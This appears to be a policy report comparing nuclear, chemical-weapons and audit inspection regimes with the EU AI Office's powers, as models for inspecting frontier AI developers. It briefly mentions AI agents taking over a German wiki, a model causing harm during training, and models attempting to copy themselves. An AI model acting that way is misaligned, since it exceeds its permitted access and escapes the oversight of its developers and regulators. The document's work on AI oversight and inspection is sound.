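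Nuclear declarations are also useful because the quantities have to balance. Uranium that enters a plant must come out as product or waste, or still be there. The closest equivalent in AI is probably compute accounting, in which a developer's declared jobs have to add up to the full capacity of its chips. The inspector would need to get the chip count from a source other than the developer, perhaps the manufacturer's sales records. Incident logs and safety tests have no such total, so an inspector cannot find a missing entry by adding up the rest.

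The timing of a declaration matters too. The agency used to require states to submit the design of a new nuclear facility about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a later rule, they must submit it as soon as they decide to build. Iran stopped applying that rule in 2021, and the agency has received no early designs for the reactors Iran has since announced. An AI law could likewise require developers to give notice when they decide to start a large training run, as well as before they release the model, because a model can do harm during training, as in the Australian hack.

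Independent measurement is harder for AI inspectors to copy. Nuclear inspectors could tell from plutonium samples how and roughly when North Korea had produced the material, regardless of what it told them. Tests of an AI model reveal much less about how its developer trained it. METR's check of agents' messages against transcripts was closer to independent measurement, but OpenAI had supplied both. A hash record of data centre traffic, taken by the inspector's own equipment, would be a better equivalent.

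Monitoring of a developer's chips could not have long gaps, because computing leaves no material that inspectors could weigh afterwards. If inspectors return to Iran, they can at least weigh whatever uranium they find, although they may never learn what happened to the rest. But if a developer switched off the monitoring for a month, the inspector would have only the developer's own records of what the chips did, so an unexplained interruption should itself count as a breach.

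Intelligence from member states pointed the agency to two sites that might explain its puzzling samples from North Korea. An inspector of AI developers might get similar help from employees or competitors. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 reportedly followed a warning from another company. Governments may be less helpful. The United States had strong reasons to expose North Korea. It probably knows more than any other government about American developers, but in September 2026 it asked two of them to keep new models from British testers. An inspector would have to check tips from rivals carefully, as the agency did when it compared the satellite pictures with its own samples.

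The agency's rule for reporting refusals would be the easiest to adopt, since it needs no new technology and no access to the developer. Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart has a published duty to announce that a developer has refused a request, and Parliament learned about Mythos 5.1 from a letter. A law could require the inspector to publish every refusal within, say, 30 days and to state which rules it could not verify compliance with as a result, without accusing the developer of breaking them. Because the Board delayed for 15 months over Iran, it would be sensible to make publication automatic instead of requiring a vote.

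Voluntary agreements could also include a notice period. North Korea had to give three months' notice before leaving the NPT, during which the agency could still insist on its rights and the Board could report the refusal. An AI developer can leave its testing agreement with the American centre at any time. If it had to give three months' notice and keep cooperating in the meantime, the inspector could at least ask for the most important records before the agreement ended and report publicly if the developer withheld them.

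## Chemical weapons inspectors in private plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest precedent for international inspection of AI developers because its inspectors also visit private companies, which make plastics, pesticides and dyes and want to keep their recipes from competitors. Nuclear inspectors mostly visit facilities that governments own or license closely. The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans its 193 member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The convention binds governments, not companies, so inspectors depend on national law to get into a plant whose owner objects.

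### From a declaration to a visit

A chemical company reports to its country's national authority, a government office that every OPCW member must have, and the authority passes the data to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain declares each year's activities within 90 days of the end of the year. It must also declare planned work at least 90 days before the year begins for the most dangerous chemicals and 60 days before for less dangerous ones. Inspectors can therefore compare what a plant did with what its owner had said it would do.

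The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, which determine how the OPCW selects plants for inspection and how much notice the plants get. The notice periods below come from the American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

| Chemicals at the plant | Example | How the OPCW selects plants | Notice of a routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, a nerve agent | by risk | 24 hours |
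| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | by risk | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | at random, with weights | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals made in quantity | methanol | at random, with weights | 120 hours |

The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* describes a random draw that takes into account geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site. Neither a company selected this way nor its government has reason to feel accused, which makes the visit much easier to accept.

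The OPCW inspects few industrial sites each year. It approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) notes that 241 a year was normal before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so at 241 a year the average site would be inspected about once in twenty years, although plants with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals are inspected more often. The pandemic also showed how much inspections depend on travel. India received 25 in 2019 and only 7 in 2020, according to its national authority, NACWC.

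There are so few frontier developers that an AI inspector could easily visit each one every year. A random draw would still be useful for choosing which training runs or test reports to examine, since a developer that could not predict the choice would have to keep all its records in order.

When inspectors arrive, the company briefs them on the plant, its safety rules and any restrictions on access. In India the briefing can take up to three hours, according to NACWC. At a Schedule 3 plant, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to check that the activities match the declaration and, in particular, that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They need the second check because a company could declare its phosgene accurately and also make a nerve agent in the next building.

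Government officials accompany the inspectors throughout. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads the visits and escorts the inspectors. The 1998 act also requires an FBI agent to accompany each team, but it bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies. Congress presumably wanted to assure companies that admitting weapons inspectors would not lead to fines for environmental or safety violations. An AI law could similarly keep copyright and competition officials out of inspections, because developers may fear them more than they fear safety inspectors.

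### How the right reaches a company

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reminds members that they all have to adopt national measures to carry out the convention, but many have not finished. By the OPCW's counts from around 2020, about 120 of the 193 members had laws that covered all the basic requirements, about 40 had partial laws and the rest had none. Many of the countries without full laws have little chemical industry, so the gap is probably less serious than it looks. But a government without full laws may owe the OPCW access to a plant and have no legal means of making the owner admit inspectors.

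Britain closed this gap with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which gives the energy department, DESNZ, its powers as national authority. The American act of 1998 is a better guide for AI because it sets out step by step what happens when a company refuses an inspection.

The government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply to a judge for an administrative search warrant. They must swear, among other things, that the plant is subject to reporting and routine inspection, that the OPCW selected it by the agreed procedure and that the visit would not exceed the annual limits. The judge must then promptly issue the warrant. Officials don't need evidence that the company has done anything wrong.

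The 1998 civil penalties are up to $25,000 for wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection, with each day of obstruction counting as a new violation, and up to $5,000 for failing to keep or hand over required records. A person who knowingly does either can also go to prison for up to a year, and a court can order the company to comply. A year of obstruction would cost up to about $9.1 million at the 1998 rate, so, as with the Defense Production Act, the prison term would deter a frontier developer more than the fine.

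The act also lets the president refuse a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security. This covers both routine inspections and the challenge inspections that members can demand when they suspect cheating. The convention gives members no such general right, so a refusal that the act allows could still violate the treaty.

A similar exception in an AI law would do much more damage. Most chemical plants have little to do with national security, but the American government already treats the most capable AI models as a security matter, as its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. A president would therefore have a plausible reason to refuse almost any foreign inspection of a frontier developer.

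In return for access, Congress gave companies strong protection. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine data on finances, prices, sales, staff, research or patents. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. An official or OPCW employee who leaks a company's confidential information can go to prison for up to five years. A company that loses a trade secret can sue the American government for compensation. If it presents enough initial evidence that an inspector took or revealed the secret, the government has to disprove the claim.

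### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. For undeclared sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, which any member can request anywhere in another member's territory, including on a private company's premises. Under the convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members should first try to settle their doubts by talking whenever possible. The convention's notification rules require a request to name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, and the suspected breach.

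The accused state may not refuse the inspection. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, inspectors need the state's agreement to enter additional places.

A state that wants to cheat can still have five days to hide evidence. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can then negotiate over the boundary of the site, but it must let them inside that boundary within 108 hours of landing. The inspectors can watch the exits for most of that period, which makes it hard to remove a reactor vessel but does little to stop someone from burning papers or deleting files.

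In the United States, if the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This may be hard to get, because the foreign government making the accusation might be unwilling to reveal its evidence, such as satellite pictures or an informer, to an American judge. The convention allows states to respect their constitutional limits on searches, but they must then find another way to answer the accusation.

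No member has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for one.

States probably avoid requesting an inspection partly because they fear a clean result. If the inspectors arrive after five days and find nothing, the accused state will claim innocence, whether or not it has moved the evidence. The accuser will have revealed some of its intelligence and may face an inspection in return. The long disuse adds to this reluctance, because the first request would now look extraordinarily hostile.

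States also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. When the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets in 2018 after a suspected chemical attack on Douma, an OPCW fact-finding team was already on its way to Damascus. A 2013 decision also let members ask the OPCW to inspect suspected Syrian sites without a formal challenge. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing. A challenge would have given the inspectors a firmer legal right to enter, but they would still have needed safe passage through a war zone.

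A more favourable explanation is that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating, so no inspection is needed. This may be true of some states, but the threat did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons and used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Fernando Arias, then director-general of the OPCW, told its council in March 2026 that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan were a serious concern, but that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. An AI inspection body with the same rule would have to wait for one government to accuse a leading company in another country, and governments would often have commercial and diplomatic reasons not to. It would be better if the inspectors had the right to start an investigation themselves.

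### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. It also declared 26 sites, but the OPCW later found reason to suspect another 100, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

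From 2014 an OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The OPCW would not send the team without its expert, so the talks in Damascus stopped for nearly two years. Syria could stop the work by rejecting one person, without having to turn inspectors away from a site. An AI developer could do the same by objecting to an evaluator's nationality or previous employer, so a law should let a developer object only on stated grounds and within a short time.

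In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member in this way. President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not correct its declaration.

The government that took power after Assad fell in December 2024 opened Syria's chemical sites to inspectors, and later the suspected nuclear site. From March 2025 to March 2026, the OPCW visited 20 locations, interviewed experts from the old programme and collected about 6,000 documents. The Syrian authorities also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Syria's delegate told the Security Council that inspectors had unrestricted access.

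OPCW inspectors lost some evidence in Syria. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but the area was too dangerous to visit until late January 2026. When the inspectors arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day they said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

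This may have been an accident, and the authorities promised to investigate. Still, an AI inspector should get copies of important records as soon as it learns of them, even from a cooperative company, rather than ask the company to keep them safe until a visit. The OPCW handled the aftermath well. It had a duty to share such information with all members and did so within a week, whereas the nuclear agency's Board took 15 months to report Iran.

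In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The next month Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites and munitions that the old government had hidden, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and in August verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* describes as unfilled. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

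The inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's declaration, but they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues by March 2026. Defence24 gave the same figure in September. Better access helps less when the old government has destroyed records, mines block the way to some sites, and experts still have tens of thousands of pages to read.

### What managed access protects

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, for example, gives the inspected state a right to manage access at plants that make unscheduled chemicals. Under the rules for challenge inspections, the host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or admit only one inspector to an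 especially sensitive area. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

An OPCW team can bring an instrument that identifies the substances in a sample and set its software to report only those on an agreed list. The inspectors learn whether the sample contains a listed chemical but not what else is in it, so the company's recipe stays secret.

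The same setting can hide a weapon that is not on the convention's schedules. The schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Until they were added, an analysis limited to scheduled chemicals would have missed them.

Nobody outside the OPCW and the governments concerned can say how often managed access has weakened a routine inspection, because the detailed reports are confidential. The publicly known findings are mostly mistakes in declarations, not secret weapons production. This could mean that the industry has almost nothing to hide or that inspections are too limited to find much. In Syria, verification failed because the former government left sites off its declaration and kept an expert out of the country, not because of a company's trade secrets.

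Managed access also limits how much sensitive information inspectors hold that others might steal. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. The OPCW's budget for 2026 includes about €1.75 million for a fund that covers cybersecurity and the protection of its buildings. An AI inspection body would be at least as attractive a target, particularly if it held model weights, so it should examine the weights on the developer's premises and not take copies.

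Developers could adapt the chemical weapons inspectors' software to their own records. An inspector's program could search every incident log and report only the types of entry on an agreed list, such as attempts by a model to copy itself, without revealing customers' conversations or training methods. The program would miss any misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list, so the inspector would need the right to add to the list and to read a random sample of complete entries in a supervised room.

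## American audit inspectors and Chinese accounting firms

For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors away from the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. The authorities granted access in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress set up in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. Unlike the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, they had no treaty to rely on.

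The board's inspectors check the auditor's work rather than the company's accounts. They choose an audit and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence by reading the working papers, which are the notes, calculations and copied documents behind the auditor's opinion. If a company claimed to have $200 million in cash, for example, the papers should show that the auditor confirmed this with the bank rather than relying on the company's statement.

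The board has strong powers within the United States. A firm must register with it before auditing a company listed there, and must then hand over papers and testify when the board asks. If a firm refuses, the board can fine it or cancel its registration, which would bar it from auditing those companies.

### Why the papers stayed in China

About 47 accounting firms in China had registered with the PCAOB by May 2013 (PCAOB 2013), so they owed it the same cooperation as American firms. But Chinese rules from 2009 required them to keep their working papers in mainland China, and the state secrets law restricted what they could show to foreigners. Chinese law defines a state secret broadly, and many of the companies they audited belonged to the state. Since 2020, China's securities law has also barred anyone in the country from giving documents about securities business to foreign regulators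 without official approval.

An accountant in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by complying with an American request for papers, and American law by refusing it. In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets and the board, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers. In January 2014 an SEC judge barred the affiliates from auditing US-listed companies for six months. They appealed and settled a year later for $500,000 each, so the ban never took effect. Enforcing it would have left many large Chinese companies without an auditor, and the firms still could not have handed over the papers without the Chinese government's permission.

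The board was willing to work through Chinese regulators, and had signed agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some of which faced similar legal restrictions. According to the board's account, quoted in Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before the inspectors saw them. They would allow access only under a cooperation agreement, but repeatedly took positions that prevented the two sides from completing one or carrying it out. A government that reviews the papers first can remove the most damaging pages, and the inspectors may never find out.

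### Agreements that produced little

In July 2011 a delegation from the board and the SEC went to Beijing to begin what the board's chairman, James Doty, called "accelerated efforts" towards an agreement, according to Journal of Accountancy. The following year China agreed to let the board make observational visits. The board still could not get permission to inspect firms on the ground, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Announces Agreement With China On Production Of Audit Work Papers*.

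The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in May 2013 that let the board request audit papers for investigations of suspected wrongdoing, but not for routine inspections. Shearman & Sterling's *PCAOB Announces Agreement with China* (2013) called it an important step "in theory". The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) could refuse a request if the papers held "sensitive information", and it decided case by case what was sensitive, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*.

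Thomson Reuters' *U.S. and China Sign Historic Agreement on Audit Firm Supervision* adds that a pilot inspection in 2016–17 did not solve the problem either, and that the board removed the memorandum from its website in 2020. The board complained that it had not received documents and testimony in time. China replied that the two sides had cooperated successfully in many cases. Both claims could be true, because Chinese officials could point to the papers they had supplied, while the inspectors needed every paper from any audit they chose.

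### How the trading ban works

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented a large part of its sales. The SEC later put the invented sales at more than $300 million. The scandal helped the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, which was already before the U.S. Congress, become law that December. The act sets out three steps.

The board first determines that it cannot "inspect or investigate completely" the audit firms in a foreign jurisdiction because of a position taken by the authorities there. The SEC then identifies every listed company that used one of those firms for its annual report. If the SEC identifies the same company three years in a row, it must ban trading in the company's shares on American exchanges and in the off-exchange markets it regulates.

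A company can end its first ban by hiring an auditor that the board has inspected to the SEC's satisfaction. If the SEC identifies the company again after that, even for one year, the ban returns for at least five years. A foreign company that the SEC has identified must also disclose how much of it foreign governments own and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on its board of directors.

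On 29 December 2022 Congress shortened the period to two years. The amended text, which GovInfo publishes, also covers obstruction by an authority in any foreign jurisdiction. The original covered only authorities where the auditor had its office, so if Beijing had blocked the inspection of a Hong Kong firm, there could have been a dispute over whether Beijing's position or that of the Hong Kong authorities counted.

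The act does not require evidence that a company has falsified its accounts. It also punishes companies that had no legal way to let the inspectors in, which is unfair to them and makes sense only as a way to put pressure on their government. Once the period is over, the SEC cannot spare a company. This made the threat more credible, because a ban would also have cost American investors money, and officials free to choose might have kept postponing it. The board still has to judge whether its access is complete, so a government would try to influence that decision.

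### From the threat to the inspections

The board made its first determinations on 16 December 2021, for mainland China and Hong Kong. PCAOB (2021) counted 15 firms there that had signed audit reports over 13 months for 191 companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total. Trading bans could have started in 2024, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

In March 2022 the board opened investigations of two firms in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, and the CSRC started helping with its document requests the next month. China's position softened in April, according to Orrick (2022). That month the CSRC also proposed to drop a rule that Chinese regulators should lead any inspection in China. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement.

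The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the agreement's three main terms. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities. Inspectors would see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits. The agreement is not public, and Davis Polk notes that the American and Chinese regulators each published their own account of it.

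The PCAOB had signed agreements with China before, so it tested this one. By its own account, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, which is based in mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies.

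The inspectors began with five audits and added three more during their work, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. This tested whether China would accept choices it had no time to prepare for. The inspectors requested one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and received both on time. They gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August and had finished taking testimony by 11 November.

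The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, and Chinese regulators still transferred the documents and arranged for the witnesses to appear. That probably made the agreement easier for the Chinese government to accept, since foreign officials were not collecting evidence in China on their own authority. But the government gave up the right to choose the files and remove pages.

On 15 December 2022 the board voted to cancel its determinations. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, agreed in remarks published by CCH that China had complied, "at least in 2022".

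The board credits the act with this result, and the timing supports that view. Talks had gone on for over a decade, and the two sides reached agreement about eight months after the first determinations. China may have had other reasons to settle, because shares in its American-listed companies had fallen steeply in early 2022 and officials wanted to reassure investors, though fear of a ban was one cause of that fall.

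### What nobody had seen

The first reports came out on 10 May 2023. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they examined and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB defines these as cases where the auditor failed to obtain enough appropriate evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or internal financial controls. According to CFO Dive, the problems involved the testing of controls, goodwill, revenue, journal entries and the auditors' independence.

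An audit is deficient when the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the company's accounts, which may still be accurate. Eight audits are a small sample, and the inspectors had picked difficult ones. Still, across all the firms the board inspected in 2022, about 40% of audits had a deficiency of this kind. If each of the eight had independently had the same 40% chance, inspectors would have found seven or more deficient audits less than 1% of the time. The real probability is higher because audits by the same firm tend to share faults, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

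Erica Williams, then the board's chair, said that high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection and that the board had found similar problems in other countries. So the Chinese firms may have been no worse than other firms that had never been inspected. That would fit with the refusals having come from the government, since even a firm with perfect papers would then have had to withhold them. High rates in first inspections also suggest that auditors do worse work when nobody checks them. Both firms belonged to global networks whose members elsewhere had been through many inspections, but this had not prevented the problems.

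The external auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord are in a similar position to the Chinese firms before 2022, because no public body inspects their work. An AI inspection body with a small staff could follow the PCAOB's example and read the auditors' files on a few models each year. This would show how carefully the auditors had checked the developer's claims, but the body would still need some access to the developer to check whether the files were complete.

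### Access since 2023

The board returned to Hong Kong in 2023 for a larger round of inspections covering about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi and the games company NetEase, according to unnamed sources in Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. The two firms inspected in 2022 had 40% of the market for these audits, and the board expected its inspections to cover firms with 99% of the market by the end of 2023. Two years earlier, the board could not read the files of PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In November 2023 it fined them $7 million in total because staff had cheated in training tests.

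Some people in Washington doubt that the access is complete. Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, said new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance.

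These suspicions are hard to settle because a missing page is much harder to notice than a refusal. The board can look for gaps by comparing the papers with testimony and by adding audits to an inspection at short notice, as it did in 2022, but this takes staff and money. CFO Brew's *PCAOB seeks input on its strategic priorities* reports that the SEC has cut the board's budget by nearly 10%. An access law backed by a severe penalty is less useful if inspectors cannot afford to check whether the records they receive are complete.

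### Which market an AI developer needs

The American act worked because Beijing changed its position to protect Chinese companies, not because the companies defied their government. Anyone who wants to use market access in the same way against an AI developer needs to know whether the developer or its government is refusing inspection.

If the developer itself refuses inspection, the threat of losing a foreign market of moderate size may be enough to change its mind. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion from the European Union and $2 billion from Britain, and expects an inspection to cost it $3 billion in lost secrets and lawsuits. It would leave the British market rather than admit British inspectors, but it would admit European inspectors to stay in the EU market. The European Commission, which can restrict general-purpose AI models on the EU market, therefore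 has much more leverage than Britain would have with an identical law. Britain could gain leverage by agreeing with other countries that a developer that refuses any one country's inspectors loses access to all of the countries' markets.

If the American government orders the refusal, as its export controls in effect did in June 2026, the developer's own calculation hardly matters. Suppose that $30 billion of the $50 billion in the example comes from American customers. Even if every other country closed its market, the developer would lose $20 billion, which is less than it would lose by defying the American government.

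A foreign ban could then work only by persuading the American government to change its position. With $20 billion a year at stake, the companies would have reason to lobby for permission to admit inspectors, and a government that wants American companies to lead the world might listen. It might also retaliate with tariffs or limits on chip exports. China could have retaliated in 2022 too, but it chose to settle. The United States is less likely to give way to Britain than China was to give way to the United States, because Britain has much less to withhold.

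Developers need capital and chips as well as customers. Chinese companies listed in New York to raise capital, and frontier developers need enormous amounts of it, so the United States could make a stock exchange listing conditional on inspection. Other governments might have more leverage over the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips used for AI and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. No developer could easily replace either company. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, so it seems very unlikely to withhold chips from an American company because of a missing incident log.

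The United States can inspect its own AI developers more easily than it could inspect Chinese accounting firms. It is the host state and the largest market, so its inspectors don't need another government's permission to enter. Congress could pass a law making sales depend on access, but if it doesn't, foreign governments can do little to make up for it. Foreign governments also have little leverage over a Chinese developer that earns nearly all of its money in China. Such a developer would lose little from an American or European ban, and if it publishes its model's weights, people abroad can still download the model.

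The act's timetable would be too slow for AI. Companies stay listed for many years, so a ban two or three years away is still a serious threat. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and could sell several generations of models before such a ban began. A period of perhaps 60 or 90 days would fit better, though business customers would have less time to find another supplier than investors had to sell their shares.

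The inspections in Hong Kong suggest a compromise for a host state that does not want foreign inspectors at a developer's headquarters. The state could let them read incident logs and question staff somewhere both sides accept, provided that the inspectors choose the records and see them in full. Arranging access to the models would be harder, because export controls can bar foreigners from using a model regardless of where they are.

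The act's rule on repeated obstruction would be useful for AI. British testers lost access to some new models in September 2026 and regained it within weeks, and no rule penalises a second interruption more heavily than the first. Under a law modelled on the American one, a developer that reopened its records to end a ban and later closed them again would be barred from the market immediately, and for much longer than the first time.

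## The EU AI Office's power to demand records and test models

The European Commission can legally require an AI developer to hand over records and open a model to testing, which neither the British nor the American testing centre can do. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, and exercises them through its AI Office in Brussels. They apply to general-purpose AI models, the act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. The act places the heaviest duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

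Until August the AI Office depended on developers' consent, with uneven results. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI approached the Commission on its own, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos moved more slowly, over four or five meetings. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its powers, it would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed.

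### From a letter to a recall

The Commission normally starts with a letter. According to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the act, it may ask a provider (the act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) for the documents the act already requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The letter must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they leave out.

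The AI Office can demand a provider's incident log. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to document and report serious incidents, so such a provider cannot plausibly claim that it never kept one. But an incident counts as serious only if it harms people, their rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a wiki but stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI reported it anyway, although it is unclear whether any deadline applied.

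*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model to check compliance if the information it received under Article 91 was insufficient. The Office may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. For a systemic risk investigation, it does not have to exhaust its requests for information first. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of test. The Commission can demand access through an API, a connection that lets programs query the model, or through other technical means, including source code.

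Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request corrective measures, up to restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. If a provider offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

The wording of Article 93 makes milder safety measures slower to obtain. The Commission can directly request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with the safety duties in Article 55. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises serious concern. It could fine the provider or restrict the model without an evaluation, but regulators will hesitate to take such harsh steps when they know little.

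### One ceiling for every offence

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is therefore:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceiling applies whether a provider broke the act's rules, ignored a request for information, answered it falsely, refused access to a model or ignored a request for measures. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

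Some accounts, such as Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), give a lower maximum fine for ignoring a request or denying access: 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €200 million in the example. Article 101 contains no such lower tier. The figures probably come from Article 99(5), which, as Mondaq explains, applies when providers of AI systems (products built on a model, such as chatbots) give the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

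If the maximum fine were €200 million for refusing to provide evidence and €600 million for the breach itself, a developer in breach could limit its fine by withholding the evidence. With a single ceiling for both offences, it cannot count on that. The Commission must still consider how serious an offence is and how long it lasted, so it may well fine a late reply much less than an unsafe release. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

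The fine is weaker against a company that grows quickly, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. If the company in the example tripled its turnover to €60 billion, the maximum fine that year would still be €600 million, or 1% of its current turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of delay, but it empowers the Commission to impose only fines. A developer that has already missed a deadline therefore has less reason to hurry than it would under a daily penalty.

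### How the Commission orders access

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical rules, which took effect on 10 August. To obtain access, the European Commission adopts a decision that names the technical means, the parts of the model it wants to examine, the conditions and the deadline. It can demand the model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. The access can match whatever the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also set a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

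These powers go well beyond what the British institute gets by agreement. Developers refused to give the British government their weights in 2023, and the institute has to trust them not to log its tests. The Commission can order a provider to switch off any logging that would track its work. The Commission may struggle to check that the provider has done so, though access to the hosting infrastructure would help.

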